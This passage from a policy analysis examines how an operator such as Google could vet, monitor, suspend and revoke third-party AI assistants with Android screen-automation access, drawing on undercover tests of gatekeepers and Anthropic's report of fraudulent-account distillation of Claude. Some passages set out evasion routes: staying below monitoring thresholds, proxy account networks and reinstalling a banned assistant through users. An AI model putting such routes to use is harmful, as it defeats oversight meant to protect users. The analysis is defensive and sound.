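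A limit on apps is more useful here than a limit on users. A cap of 1,000 users would reduce how much a scammer could take but wouldn't affect a spyware vendor with twelve targets. Keeping the assistant out of email, messaging and banking apps would make it much less valuable to both. It would also do this company little harm at first, since its customers want the assistant for buying groceries.

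Google's terms may not allow limited approval. The published accounts of the EU decision describe certification without mentioning a partial version, and Google would have to apply any limits to all comparable companies. If the only options are full approval or rejection, the assessor should probably approve this company. The remaining doubts are about what it might do later on servers that nobody else can see, and they would apply to almost any new developer.

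A reviewer would need a specific finding to refuse an applicant, such as a false answer about the lender or a hidden recipient of the screenshots. If the reviewer put that finding in writing, an honest company could correct any error and an appeal body could examine the decision.

If the assessor approves the company, they should record the six apps, the recipients of the data and the 24-hour deletion period in the decision. The company would have to ask before changing any of them. Under this rule, Kogan's July 2014 edit would have sent his app back to a reviewer while its surveys were still running.

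## Supervising approved developers and withdrawing access

The file on the Lisbon company would describe its owners, code and suppliers as they were in May 2027. Even if everything in it was accurate then, it could be out of date by Christmas. An operator that wants to rely on an approval for longer has to limit the developer's permissions, watch for changes, and be able to withdraw access.

### How an approval goes out of date

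Suppose a spyware vendor buys the Lisbon company that November, perhaps because the certificate is worth more to it than the grocery business. If it buys the shares, the legal entity stays the same, and so do the D-U-N-S number, the signing key and the certificate. Phones install the next update as usual. The vendor now has an assistant with real users and good references, without ever having been interviewed.

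A sale is only one of the ways in which a sound approval can stop describing the company that holds it.

| What changes | What the file still shows | What could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Someone buys the company | The same legal entity | A company register; a new bank account |
| The engineer who explained the data flows leaves | Her interview | Asking who runs the servers now |
| The company switches to another AI model | Test results for the old model | Repeating the tests |
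| A thief steals the signing key | A valid signature on every update | The company's own report; an update it didn't plan |
| The company lets other businesses send tasks through its assistant | The approved purpose | Tasks that don't fit that purpose |

A change of model is probably the easiest to overlook. Many assistants run their model on a server, so the developer can replace it without updating the app. Even an unchanged model can behave in ways that testing didn't reveal. For example, an assistant that resisted 200 hidden instructions in May might follow another one in June. The security company Eydle, quoted by Kleidermacher and Liderman, contrasts AI agents with traditional applications, which are deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same result.

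A developer's access can also grow after approval. The European Commission requires Google to give outside services any new function of a covered feature at the same time as its own services get it. A certificate issued in 2027 for screen automation could therefore cover a function in 2029 that the assessor never considered. Google could reassess assistants before a major addition, but to comply it would have to finish before Gemini got the function, delaying Gemini's update if necessary.

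### Narrow permissions and a cap on early users

The easiest protection is to approve little access to begin with. If Android itself limits the Lisbon assistant to four supermarkets and two pharmacies, a new owner can't read anyone's email without requesting more access, and that request would give the assessor a reason to look at the company again. A limit that exists only in the assistant's own code offers much less protection, because the new owner can delete it.

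A cap on the number of users limits the damage while the operator is still learning about a developer. Suppose a malicious assistant gains 2,000 devices a day and the operator catches it after 30 days. Without a cap, it would reach 60,000 devices. A cap of 5,000 would stop its growth halfway through the third day and protect the other 55,000 devices, or 92%.

The cap reduces harm somewhat less if the harm builds up daily, as it does when an assistant keeps copying messages. It cuts total exposure from 900,000 device-days (60,000 devices for an average of 15 days each) to about 144,000, a reduction of 84%. It does not shorten exposure for the first 5,000 people.

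A cap can also delay the discovery of a scam. Suppose one user in 1,000 notices something wrong and complains, and the operator investigates after 20 complaints. The uncapped assistant reaches 20 complaints on the tenth day, when it is on 20,000 devices. The capped one draws five complaints and then perhaps no more. An operator that caps new assistants should therefore look into the very first complaints about them, because a cap that protects the public may also help a scammer avoid investigation.

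If the cap expires after 30 days, a patient scammer will behave until then. An operator would do better to raise the cap to 50,000 and later remove it, for example, with a new data-flow test before each change. This is still hard on an honest start-up, because a good review in a national newspaper could fill its 5,000 places in an afternoon, and the people it turned away might never come back.

Google may not be allowed to impose such a cap in the EU. The European Commission says outside services must get access as effective as Google's own, and Gemini has no cap. Google would have to justify the limit as strictly necessary to protect Android's integrity, which seems easier for a brief cap on unknown developers than for a long one on everybody. Google could instead use the testing stage. It must let developers test the features, including through beta testing, before offering them to users,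 and a beta with a few thousand volunteers would give an assessor some real behaviour to examine.

### Logs and users' privacy

Once an assistant is in use, the operator can learn a lot about its behavior without reading users' screens. Android could record which apps the assistant opens, when it opens them, how many screenshots it takes, and whether the user had just asked for something. If a grocery assistant keeps starting sessions at three in the morning while its users are asleep, the operator should call the developer.

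Surveillance of a few people is much harder to detect. If the assistant takes 15 screenshots a day on an ordinary phone and 400 a day on each of twelve targeted phones, the average across 5,000 phones rises from 15 to about 16, which nobody would notice. The twelve stand out only if the operator compares individual phones.

That would mean Google keeping a record, phone by phone, of how people use a competitor's product. The Lisbon assistant's log would show who visits a pharmacy app every week, even if it didn't show what they buy. Google could also see which errands are popular and use that to improve Gemini. EU data protection law requires companies to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose.

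Android could instead do the counting on the phone and alert Google only when a count passes a threshold. Most people's habits would then stay private. But a developer who works out the threshold can stay just below it, and 100 screenshots a day from a journalist's phone may be enough for a spyware vendor.

The phone could keep a fuller log for about a month, stored where the assistant can't alter it, so that the user can hand it over if she suspects something. Outside researchers exposed Discover-Tech partly because Al Jazeera gave them its network logs, and a log like this would let a single journalist give researchers similar evidence without involving Google. The log would need its own lock, because a jealous partner who picks up the phone could otherwise read it.

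These logs don't cover what happens on the developer's server. To check that, an operator needs a contract that lets it send in an auditor. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* reports that under the EU's companion decision on search data, rivals get the data "locked behind contracts and audits". The Commission's explanation of the Android decision mentions no audits of approved developers. Google might be able to add them to its terms, but it would be sending auditors into its competitors' offices, so an independent certifier should probably choose the auditor and read the results.

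### Notice of a sale and repeat checks

An approved company should have to tell the certifier before it is sold. The rule should also cover smaller events that shift control, such as a new shareholder taking a 10% stake, a lender gaining the right to demand repayment, or a different company taking over the servers. While the certifier reviews the buyer, it could let the assistant keep serving existing users but grant no new permissions.

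Requiring approved developers to report changes of ownership helps even though a spyware vendor that buys one won't comply. The certifier no longer has to prove what the new owner intends, only that the company changed hands and didn't report it. A company register or a former employee may provide enough evidence. Honest companies will sometimes forget to report too, particularly when a founder's shares pass to a relative, so the certifier should ask about a first failure before imposing a ban.

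Repeat ownership checks can catch some unreported sales of approved companies. If a certifier checks once a year and a sale can happen on any day, an unreported sale goes unnoticed for six months on average. With monthly checks, the average is about two weeks. Software makes monthly checks cheap, but register entries may be out of date or false, so detection may take longer than these averages.

A data-flow review takes too much staff time to repeat monthly for every approved assistant, so the certifier could choose assistants at random. If it retests 5% of them each month, each has a 46% chance of being retested at least once within a year, and the developer can't prepare for a known date. Events such as a new signing key, a new country for the servers, or a change of AI model should also prompt a retest. The tester should use ordinary phones and accounts that the developer can't recognise.

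### Fraudulent accounts used to copy Claude

Notice and repeat checks cover only companies that the operator knows about, so they miss the real user when somebody resells access. The largest case in this field concerns AI models, not phones. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities of its model Claude. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms and its ban on commercial use from China.

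| Company | Exchanges with Claude | How Anthropic says it linked the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted its published product plans |

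The more than 16 million exchanges average roughly 700 per account. A busy programmer could plausibly make that many, so a per-account usage limit would have caught few accounts. Moonshot's accounts must have been busier, since "hundreds" of them produced 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 each.

Much of the access came through commercial proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access to them. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Checking who opened an account would at best have identified someone working for the proxy.

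Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts with one another. Its example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which is harmless by itself but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

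In response, Anthropic says it has built software to detect such patterns and is sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it calls the routes that fraudsters exploited most. Those routes exist to let in students, volunteers and small firms, who will now find it harder to get access. Anthropic was still developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for copying.

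Anthropic attributes each campaign to its developer with "high confidence", and says that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. A shared payment method is good evidence that accounts belong together, and metadata that leads to a named researcher is stronger evidence. But the post doesn't include or describe the metadata, and it contains no reply from the three companies. Anthropic competes with them and uses the episode to argue for export controls it already supported. The post is detailed enough to take seriously as a description of how resale works, but only Anthropic and its partners have seen the evidence behind the case against each company.

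Android's certifiers should expect less from the same method, because Google cannot see what happens on a rival assistant's server. Copying a model also takes an enormous number of requests, which made the pattern visible. A spyware vendor that rents access to an approved assistant to read twelve people's messages would leave almost no pattern.

### Outsiders who use an approved company's access

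Resale on a phone would probably look like a business partnership. The Lisbon company might let a pharmacy chain's software send orders to its assistant, which is harmless, and then offer the same connection to anyone who pays. The company that passed every check would still hold the certificate, but strangers would decide what the assistant does. A certifier could require separate approval for such arrangements and test compliance by posing as a customer. The company would fail the test if its sales staff offered access without asking who was calling.

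Sometimes the approved company is a victim, as when a contractor keeps his password after the project ends or a thief takes an administrator's laptop. Shutting the whole company out would punish its customers for somebody else's crime and discourage other companies from reporting thefts. If each employee and contractor has separate credentials, the operator can cancel one person's access in minutes without interrupting the rest. A stolen signing key is more serious because the thief can sign updates that phones will accept, so the operator has to block new updates until the company has replaced the key.

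When someone misuses an approved developer's credentials, it's hard to tell at first whether the developer took part or lost control of them. The Hermit spyware was signed with an Apple certificate issued to 3-1 Mobile, and no one has established whether the company lent, sold or lost it. Because an operator has to stop the misuse before it knows what happened, it has good reason to have a measure short of a permanent ban.

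### Suspension and revocation in the EU decision

The EU decision lets Google suspend assistants that use the restricted features or revoke their certification. According to Wolters Kluwer, paragraph 131 lets Google suspend an assistant temporarily when it is "in possession of a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has been engaging in practices that can cause users severe and immediate harm. The developer can appeal a revocation.

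As quoted, the suspension rule requires evidence of what the assistant has been doing, but those practices only need to be capable of causing harm, so Google would not have to wait for a user to lose money. If a test phone shows the assistant sending screenshots of a banking app to an undisclosed server, that ought to be enough for suspension.

The rule works much less well when the concern is a suspicious owner. Suppose Google learns that a surveillance firm has secretly bought the Lisbon company, while the assistant goes on ordering groceries as before. Nothing the assistant has done threatens anyone. Mozilla stopped trusting TrustCor's new certificates because of its business connections, without proof of misuse, but Google apparently couldn't suspend an assistant under paragraph 131 for a similar reason. It might be able to revoke the certification instead, particularly if its terms require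 companies to report a sale. Google's draft terms will have to cover the grounds for revocation, how long a suspension may last, and whether access continues during an appeal, none of which Wolters Kluwer describes.

#### How much evidence Google needs

Wolters Kluwer's main objection is that the decision sets no standard for the evidence, which might have to be conclusive or only consistent with Google's own account of what a rival is doing. Wolters Kluwer compares the power to Google's existing tools for disabling apps remotely, such as Play Protect, which it says have a documented record of false alarms.

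Google executives Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that Google and the phone makers must keep the authority to suspend and revoke access as well as approve it. They call a qualification process without strong enforcement by the platform "mere security theater".

Google seems to have most of the suspension and revocation powers its executives ask for, if Wolters Kluwer reads the measures correctly. The phone makers have a better complaint, because the powers Wolters Kluwer describes belong to Google. A manufacturer that caught an assistant misbehaving on its own phones would presumably have to send the evidence to Google and wait.

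A simple calculation helps to show how much evidence is reasonable. Let p be the probability that the assistant is malicious, H the harm that a suspension would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the suspension if it isn't. Suspending is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as saying that p must exceed C ÷ (H + C). Suppose that three more days of a malicious assistant would cost its users €400,000, and that a three-day suspension would cost an honest company and its customers €100,000. Google should then suspend at any probability above 20%. A permanent ban is different. It might destroy an honest company worth €3 million in order to prevent a further €1 million of harm, and on those figures Google should be more than 75% sure.

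The amounts are invented, but the point should hold for most assistants. A short suspension can be justified by evidence far too weak for revocation, so requiring conclusive proof for both would be a mistake. The rule's reference to severe and *immediate* harm fits this reasoning, because if the harm is months away, Google has time to investigate first.

Google doesn't bear the cost C when it wrongly suspends a rival. The rival loses customers, and some of them go to Gemini. Left to itself, Google would therefore suspend on weaker evidence than the public interest justifies. A Commission penalty for wrongful suspension would shift some of the cost to Google, but only if the Commission could tell a wrongful suspension from a reasonable mistake, which is hard without a standard of evidence.

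### Fast suspension and the risk to honest rivals

Withdrawing access quickly can be rough on users. Tech Digest's *Google restricts Gemini users over terms violations linked to third-party tools* reports that in February 2026 Google cut off a number of users, including paying subscribers, over their use of outside AI tools. Some said they had lost access without warning, in some cases to Gmail as well. Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said that a "massive increase" in malicious use of Antigravity, Google's AI coding platform, had prompted the action and was degrading the service. Google may well have had a real attack to stop, but it's hard to see why that required taking away anyone's email.

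These were users, not certified developers, but the same thing could happen to a developer whose business runs on Google accounts. A suspension should cover only the restricted feature and not affect the company's email, advertising or other apps. The company will need its email to read the reasons for the suspension and to appeal.

Suspension also hurts people who depend on the assistant, such as the Lisbon company's customers who order their prescriptions through it. Google could begin by blocking new users and background activity while still allowing tasks that the user starts and watches. If an assistant were draining bank accounts, Google would have to block everything at once.

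Google could reduce the danger of abuse by setting itself deadlines when it suspends a developer. It might send written reasons within a day, and let the suspension lapse after a week unless an independent certifier confirms it. The certifier could review sensitive evidence in confidence, so that Google wouldn't have to show a spyware vendor how it was caught. A week may be too short to analyse a difficult case, and Google would then have to persuade the certifier to extend the suspension.

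Google has already accepted some restraints of this kind in Britain, though for its Play store's app review and not for agent interfaces. In commitments involving the competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, it promised to apply its published policies fairly, to publish an annual transparency report, and not to treat a UK developer adversely solely for complaining or appealing. The promise about appeals would be worth copying in the EU, where a small company might otherwise hesitate to challenge the operator that will decide on its next application. Outsiders would learn more from a yearly count of suspensions, including how many were reversed on appeal, than from a general assurance of fairness.

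Outside scrutiny matters because the Commission can't watch every decision. Wolters Kluwer borrows a distinction from the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz between police patrols, where a regulator looks for violations, and fire alarms, where the people affected report them. It argues that the final measures rely too much on patrols because Google has to publish so little. Suspensions do have a fire alarm, since a company that loses its access knows the same day and has a strong reason to complain. But if Google mistakenly leaves a front company's access in place, nobody complains until someone discovers what the company has been doing.

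The Commission says it will monitor Google "in particular over the coming two years". Counted from July 2026, that period ends about a year after most of the features have to work. Many of the first difficult suspensions could easily come after the period ends.

### After access ends

Revoking access stops an assistant from collecting more data, but it can't retrieve what the developer has already copied. The operator should tell users which apps the assistant could see and for how long, so they can change passwords and warn the people who wrote to them. It should also save the assistant's code and logs for investigators before the developer can delete them.

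A banned assistant might also regain access through its users. If Google's executives are right that users can grant screen automation to any app, the developer could send everyone a message blaming a technical problem and explaining which setting to change. People who have relied on the assistant for months would tend to believe it. Android should therefore block this bypass for apps that lost their certification for harming users, or at least show the reason before the user agrees. Assistants that failed certification on a technicality could keep it.

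Before it bans anyone, the operator also has to decide whether to act on one account or wait until it has found the others. If it removes a single account, the owner learns that something exposed it, and a network like the proxy services that Anthropic described will replace it. Waiting lets the operator remove the whole group together, but victims continue to be harmed in the meantime. A week's wait may be acceptable if the accounts are copying model answers. If an assistant is emptying bank accounts, the operator should block it immediately and look for related accounts afterwards.

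To recognise a banned developer's next company, the operator has to keep a record of the old company's directors, phone numbers, payment details, signing keys and servers. Some of these matches are much stronger evidence than others. If the operator compares a banned company with 10,000 honest ones, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of using the same web host, about 200 will match. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sharing a phone number, the expected number of false matches is 0.1. A shared host should only prompt a search for a second connection, but a shared phone number justifies asking the applicant about it directly.

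The names of directors and staff stay useful longest, but keeping them can do lasting harm to people who did nothing wrong. The file would list an engineer whom the front company deceived alongside the director who hired her. The operator should record what each person did, tell them when the record is used against them, and let them respond. Otherwise, an honest company that later employs the engineer could have its application rejected without learning why.

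## Measuring whether vetting stops determined adversaries

An operator can't learn how well its vetting works from its own records. The records list the applicants it refused and the developers it later banned, but an undetected front looks like any other approved company. Suppose ten fronts apply, vetting stops eight, and the operator later discovers one of the two it let in. Based on its records, it stopped eight of nine, or 89%. If it discovers neither, its apparent success rate rises to 100%, so poor monitoring makes vetting look more effective.

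One way around this is to send in fake applicants and count how many get through. Academics and government auditors have done this to company-formation agents, banks, regulators and DNA suppliers. No public test of this kind exists for agent interfaces, so how far these results apply to them depends largely on how closely each gatekeeper's job resembles that of an Android assessor.

### False acceptance and false rejection

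Vetting can wrongly admit an applicant (a false acceptance) or wrongly refuse one (a false rejection). If 1,000 honest companies and 10 fronts apply, a check that catches 80% of the fronts but wrongly refuses 5% of the honest companies produces 2 false acceptances and 50 false rejections.

| | Applied | Refused | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest companies | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Fronts | 10 | 8 | 2 |
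| Total | 1,010 | 58 | 952 |

Only 8 of the 58 refused applicants, about 14%, are fronts. Android's certifiers will need shared records of refused applicants, but a certifier that treated another's refusal as proof of bad faith would be wrong about six times out of seven. Certifiers should therefore share the reasons and evidence for each refusal along with the applicant's name.

A stricter check might catch 90% of fronts and wrongly refuse 15% of honest applicants, which would stop one more front and turn away 100 more honest companies. That could be worthwhile if a single front could do great harm through the interface, but hardly if it could do only minor harm.

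These figures are invented, and the number of front companies that apply is the hardest to measure. Undercover tests can estimate what share of fake applicants gets through, but not how many real fronts apply, because the tester decides how many fakes to send.

### Company agents and banks

For *Global Shell Games*, political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested firms that set up companies for clients. Their team sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries, asking for a company that nobody could trace to its owner. The team wrote as 21 invented customers, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). Some seemed harmless, and others resembled corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. Nearly half of the firms didn't collect the ID the rules required, according to BYU News' *No ID needed to form shell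 company, study finds*.

The team also varied the wording of the emails. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that offering to pay a premium made firms less likely to follow the rules, and that mentioning international law had no significant effect. Customers who looked like corruption risks got fewer replies, but compliance with the rules fell too. Allred, Findley and colleagues found in *Anonymous shell companies* that firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied less than firms in developing countries or tax havens. It would therefore be a mistake for an assessor to relax because an applicant's paperwork came from a respectable country.

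The experiment measured whether firms asked for identification, not whether they would have recognised a false answer. A front with a hired director could have satisfied every firm that asked, so the share willing to serve a well-prepared front is probably higher than the headline figure.

Android's assessors will presumably ask who the applicant is, so the main result has little bearing on them. The finding about money is more relevant, because an outside certifier may depend on applicants' fees. The fee should at least be the same whether the certifier approves or refuses the applicant.

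The researchers' later work on banks used real companies, so it is closer to the problem of a registered front company. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* describes how they incorporated a dozen companies around the world. They then approached thousands of banks and other intermediaries, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021).

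Banks are supposed to look harder at riskier customers, but Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found in *Banking bad?* that the banks they studied barely responded to either risk or reward, perhaps because staff follow routines. PoliSciData, a political science resource site, describes the effect of a risky country as real but small. The results don't measure how often banks opened accounts, because a bank that replies encouragingly to a first approach could still refuse the customer later.

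The result about routines seems likely to apply here too. An assessor with forty applications and four weeks for each will tend to send everyone the same questions, regardless of the manual's guidance on risk. An operator could check this by sending two fake applications, identical except that one includes a suspicious detail such as an unexplained loan, and seeing whether that one gets extra attention.

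### Site visits and paperwork

The best comparison between visits and paperwork comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three of its investigations tested whether fake companies could buy radioactive material suitable for a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters such material. A buyer needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or, in many states, the state regulator.

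| Test | What the fake company had | What the gatekeeper did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, 2007 | Incorporation papers and a postal address | Phoned about gaps in the form | Licence after four weeks |
| Maryland, 2007 | The same | Announced a site visit | GAO withdrew |
| Two regulators, 2015 | Rented, empty premises | Visited and asked for specifics | Both refused |
| A third regulator, 2015 | The same | Visited and accepted general assurances | Licence handed over during the visit |
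| Vendors, 2020–2022 | Websites and forged licences | Looked at the licence | Two sales; a third order failed |

The 2007 case shows how little a completed file can prove. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, describe a list of twelve screening steps, including a web search and a call to the state's company registry, which examiners could skip if nothing looked suspicious. The NRC's examiner did ask the company to certify that it would return its machines to its office between jobs. The company had no office, machines or jobs, but it faxed the certification and got its licence. The process took four weeks, the same time an Android assessor has.

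Maryland's regulator visited every new applicant as a matter of policy, and the prospect of a visit was enough to end the test there. Maryland's process also took much longer, lasting seven months including the visit, according to PBS (2007).

After this embarrassment, the NRC began to require visits to all unknown applicants and told its examiners to stop presuming good faith. GAO tested the new system in 2015 with three more companies, two of which failed to get licences. According to Woodward (2017), in *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC's Materials Licensing Program*, the regulators in those two cases wanted to see safety and security equipment in place, asked detailed questions that the investigator struggled to answer, and couldn't verify references or work history. At the third company, the investigator repeatedly said that the company took safety very seriously, and the official handed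 over the licence at the end of the visit.

NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* states that all three regulators used essentially the same guidance. The state that issued the licence later concluded that its reviewer hadn't followed all of its procedures. So requiring a visit isn't enough if the visitor accepts a promise instead of evidence.

Of the five applications in 2007 and 2015, the only one that didn't face a visit succeeded, and three of the four that did failed. This suggests that visits help, but the sample is tiny. One of the three applications in 2015 succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the true admission rate of such companies.

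GAO also made its companies easy to catch. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, GAO said it had designed the test to fail the visit and had done nothing to prepare the premises. The NRC says both refused applications were also incomplete. The regulators may have refused these companies because they looked unprepared, without realising they were fake. A real adversary would have bought some equipment and completed the form.

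The state revoked the licence, and the regulators retrained their staff. Since 2019 the guidance has required in-person visits and questions about security for every unknown applicant, according to updates on the web page for GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016). But the NRC's commissioners split 2–2 over a rule that would have strengthened checks on buyers' licences. By March 2026 the NRC still hadn't adopted GAO's recommendation that sellers of this quantity of material confirm buyers' licences with the regulator.

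That gap had already let GAO avoid the visits altogether. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes how investigators forged licences, sent copies to two vendors and paid the invoices. They then refused the deliveries so that the material went straight back. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* says that GAO set up five shell companies with websites, and that a third order failed because someone recognised the licence as fraudulent.

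Android should be able to avoid this weakness, because a phone can check a digital certificate automatically, while a vendor looks at a faxed one. The disputed user bypass is a closer parallel, because it would let a front company avoid the assessor just as the forgery let GAO avoid the regulator.

A physical visit is less useful here because an assistant's developer may have only laptops and a rented server, whereas a radioactive source needs a secure store that an inspector can look at. The nearest equivalent is to have an engineer trace a request during an interview.

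#### A fake federal agency

GAO's test of the military surplus program is a clearer example of paperwork checks failing. The US Defense Logistics Agency gives unwanted equipment to law enforcement agencies, and GAO invented a federal agency to test the process. *DOD Excess Property* (GAO, 2017) reports that the fake agency obtained over 100 controlled items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles and simulated pipe bombs.

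GAO applied to a Pentagon surplus programme as a fake agency and cited an invented statute as its legal basis, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Logistics Agency Transferred Sensitive Military Surplus to GAO Sleeper Purchasers* (2017). Fox News' *Pentagon almost gave fake cops $1M in guns, bombs* reports that the programme's staff approved everything by email and never spoke to anyone at the supposed agency. Searching for the statute or calling the department that supposedly ran the agency would probably have exposed the deception.

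This was one fake applicant, and it didn't ask for the most dangerous equipment. The Defense Logistics Agency said that a request for working firearms or aircraft would have triggered further steps, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon fixing problems that let fake federal agency get $1.2 million*. Still, investigators had also gotten through the surplus system's checks in 2006, when they posed as contractors and took about $1.1 million of sensitive equipment from two warehouses, according to GAO (2006).

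The Defense Logistics Agency now requires each participating federal agency to sign an agreement and appoint a coordinator, whom a senior executive must name in writing. This helps because the confirmation has to come from someone other than the applicant, as it does when an Android assessor rings a client's switchboard. Such confirmation works best against false claims about a real organisation, because if a front company makes no such claims, the assessor has nobody to call.

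### DNA suppliers and the cost of asking questions

Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, tested 38 companies that make DNA to order. With the knowledge of law enforcement, they ordered pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus and, in some cases, DNA related to the poison ricin. The customer used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and gave the office address of a non-profit without a laboratory. Thirty-six companies shipped. Only one asked for a third party to confirm that the customer was authorised, and it asked only about the ricin order, shipping the influenza DNA without comment.

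The suppliers could legally sell the pieces. For most of them, the test also couldn't show whether they had failed to recognise the order or had recognised it and shipped it anyway. Several members of an industry consortium said afterwards that they had recognised it. Some said that if they asked for authorisation, customers would go to less careful competitors.

Warnings alone didn't seem to help. Edison and colleagues retested eight American firms outside the consortium several weeks after law enforcement was supposed to have spoken to the suppliers. All eight shipped without checking who the customer was. French law had more effect. After publicity in 2024 about French rules that cover some such orders, suppliers serving French researchers adopted screening tools they had previously declined. The main US rules on dangerous pathogens still have a similar gap, according to a legal review,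 *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

A failure rate of 36 out of 38 is almost no evidence about Android, where certification exists to check the applicant. But the same commercial pressure could easily arise there. A certifier that asks awkward questions about lenders will be slower than one that doesn't, and even honest developers will prefer the faster one when they're in a hurry. The EU would then need to find the most lenient certifiers, perhaps by sending all of them the same fake application, and remove them.

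### The trade in code-signing certificates

Code-signing certificates are the closest comparison to certification for agents. Commercial issuers sell them to software developers after checking each developer's identity. Windows treats a signed program as coming from a verified publisher, so criminals want certificates in somebody else's name.

Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, observed this trade without buying anything. They searched 28 forums and found four leading sellers. One had opened an online shop, so they checked its stock every five minutes for 104 days and inferred 41 sales worth $16,150, or about $394 each.

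The sellers said they obtained the certificates directly from issuers. To test this, Kozák and colleagues looked for certificates in malware that matched the shop's stock by issuer, country and date. They found five, all issued to British publishers. If the dates were unrelated, the chance of all five matching was 0.0005%. The publishers were young companies, some only about a month old when they received their certificates. Kozák and colleagues couldn't tell whether the sellers had created these companies or impersonated them.

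The method can't give a false acceptance rate, because failed applications don't appear in a shop's stock, but it does show prices. The sellers active in 2017 charged $350 to $500 for standard certificates, while certificates that required stricter vetting sold for $1,600 to $3,000. The shop's owner sold both kinds and charged five to seven times as much for those with stricter vetting. The difference includes postage and profit, but it suggests that stricter vetting made fraud several times more expensive without stopping it.

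A newer case suggests much the same. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that used Microsoft's own signing service to sign malware for other criminals, including ransomware gangs, charging $5,000 to $9,000. Applicants had to pass identity validation, but Fox Tempest obtained more than 1,000 certificates, very likely with stolen American and Canadian identities. The group had run its service since at least May 2025, and Microsoft disrupted it a year later.

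These prices aren't directly comparable with those from 2017, because Fox Tempest sold a signing service. But they show that some criminals will pay thousands of dollars to look like a verified developer.

#### How applicants adapted to new checks

At an industry meeting in October 2025, people who issue code signing certificates and investigate their abuse said that most large malware campaigns rely on shell or impostor companies and seldom on stolen certificates (CA/Browser Forum, *2025-10-17 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group*, 2025). Some shell companies wait until they are three years old, when they no longer face extra checks, and then request as many certificates as they can.

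Issuers had also introduced video interviews for some applicants. Abuse fell at first, but then the adversaries began hiring people to appear on camera. For an Android assessor, this suggests that a new check may become less effective after its first few months. It also weakens the case for minimum company ages, such as Anthropic's one-year rule for small security testing firms, because a front company can meet them by waiting.

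These are practitioners' impressions, and the minutes give few counts. The best large dataset doesn't show how common fronts are. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collected 23,252 abused certificates from publicly trusted issuers, but could determine how the abuser got the certificate for only 602. Of these, 284 involved stolen signing keys, 193 stolen identities and 125 fake identities, so key theft doesn't look rare in that small sample.

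Android certification should be harder to defeat than code signing, because it tests the assistant as well as the developer's identity. A criminal with a Windows certificate can sign malware the same day, whereas an approved agent is of little use until people install it. People at the industry meeting thought abuse on Apple's and Google's more tightly controlled systems was rarer but more harmful, and more often involved states. The certificate trade is therefore better evidence about scammers than about the adversaries most likely to build a good assistant.

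### Why repeated attempts are not independent

If a check catches 80% of fronts and each attempt is independent, a front that tries three times gets in with probability

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or about 49%

Allowing three attempts would admit about five of the ten fronts in the earlier example instead of two, but it would also almost eliminate false rejections. At a 5% error rate, the chance of wrongly refusing the same honest company three times is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

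But real attempts are rarely independent, because the chance that a second attempt succeeds depends on why the first one failed and what the applicant and the vetters learned from it.

| What happens after a refusal | Chance of admission on each attempt | Chance of entry within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts are independent | 20%, 20%, 20% | 49% |
| The front can't fix what gave it away | 20%, 0%, 0% | 20% |
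| The operator recognises most returning fronts | 20%, 5%, 5% | 28% |
| The front learns from each refusal | 20%, 35%, 50% | 74% |

The later odds are invented, but some front companies in the certificate trade do learn and look for lenient issuers. Zhao and colleagues found that abusers apply to issuers in countries with lax identity checks. They also found 3,484 groups of certificates in which the same entity had obtained several, sometimes by altering its name slightly. Kozák and colleagues had earlier seen the same trick in their malware sample, where over a third of the publisher names matched another name once they removed punctuation and endings such as "Ltd".

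The issuers failed to link those publishers, though a simple name comparison would have done so. Linking fronts across issuers is harder because competitors are wary of sharing information. According to the CA/Browser Forum, earlier attempts to share it raised antitrust concerns that issuers were conspiring to blacklist customers. People at the meeting suggested sending reports to the police or a national cyber incident team, which could analyse them and warn the issuers.

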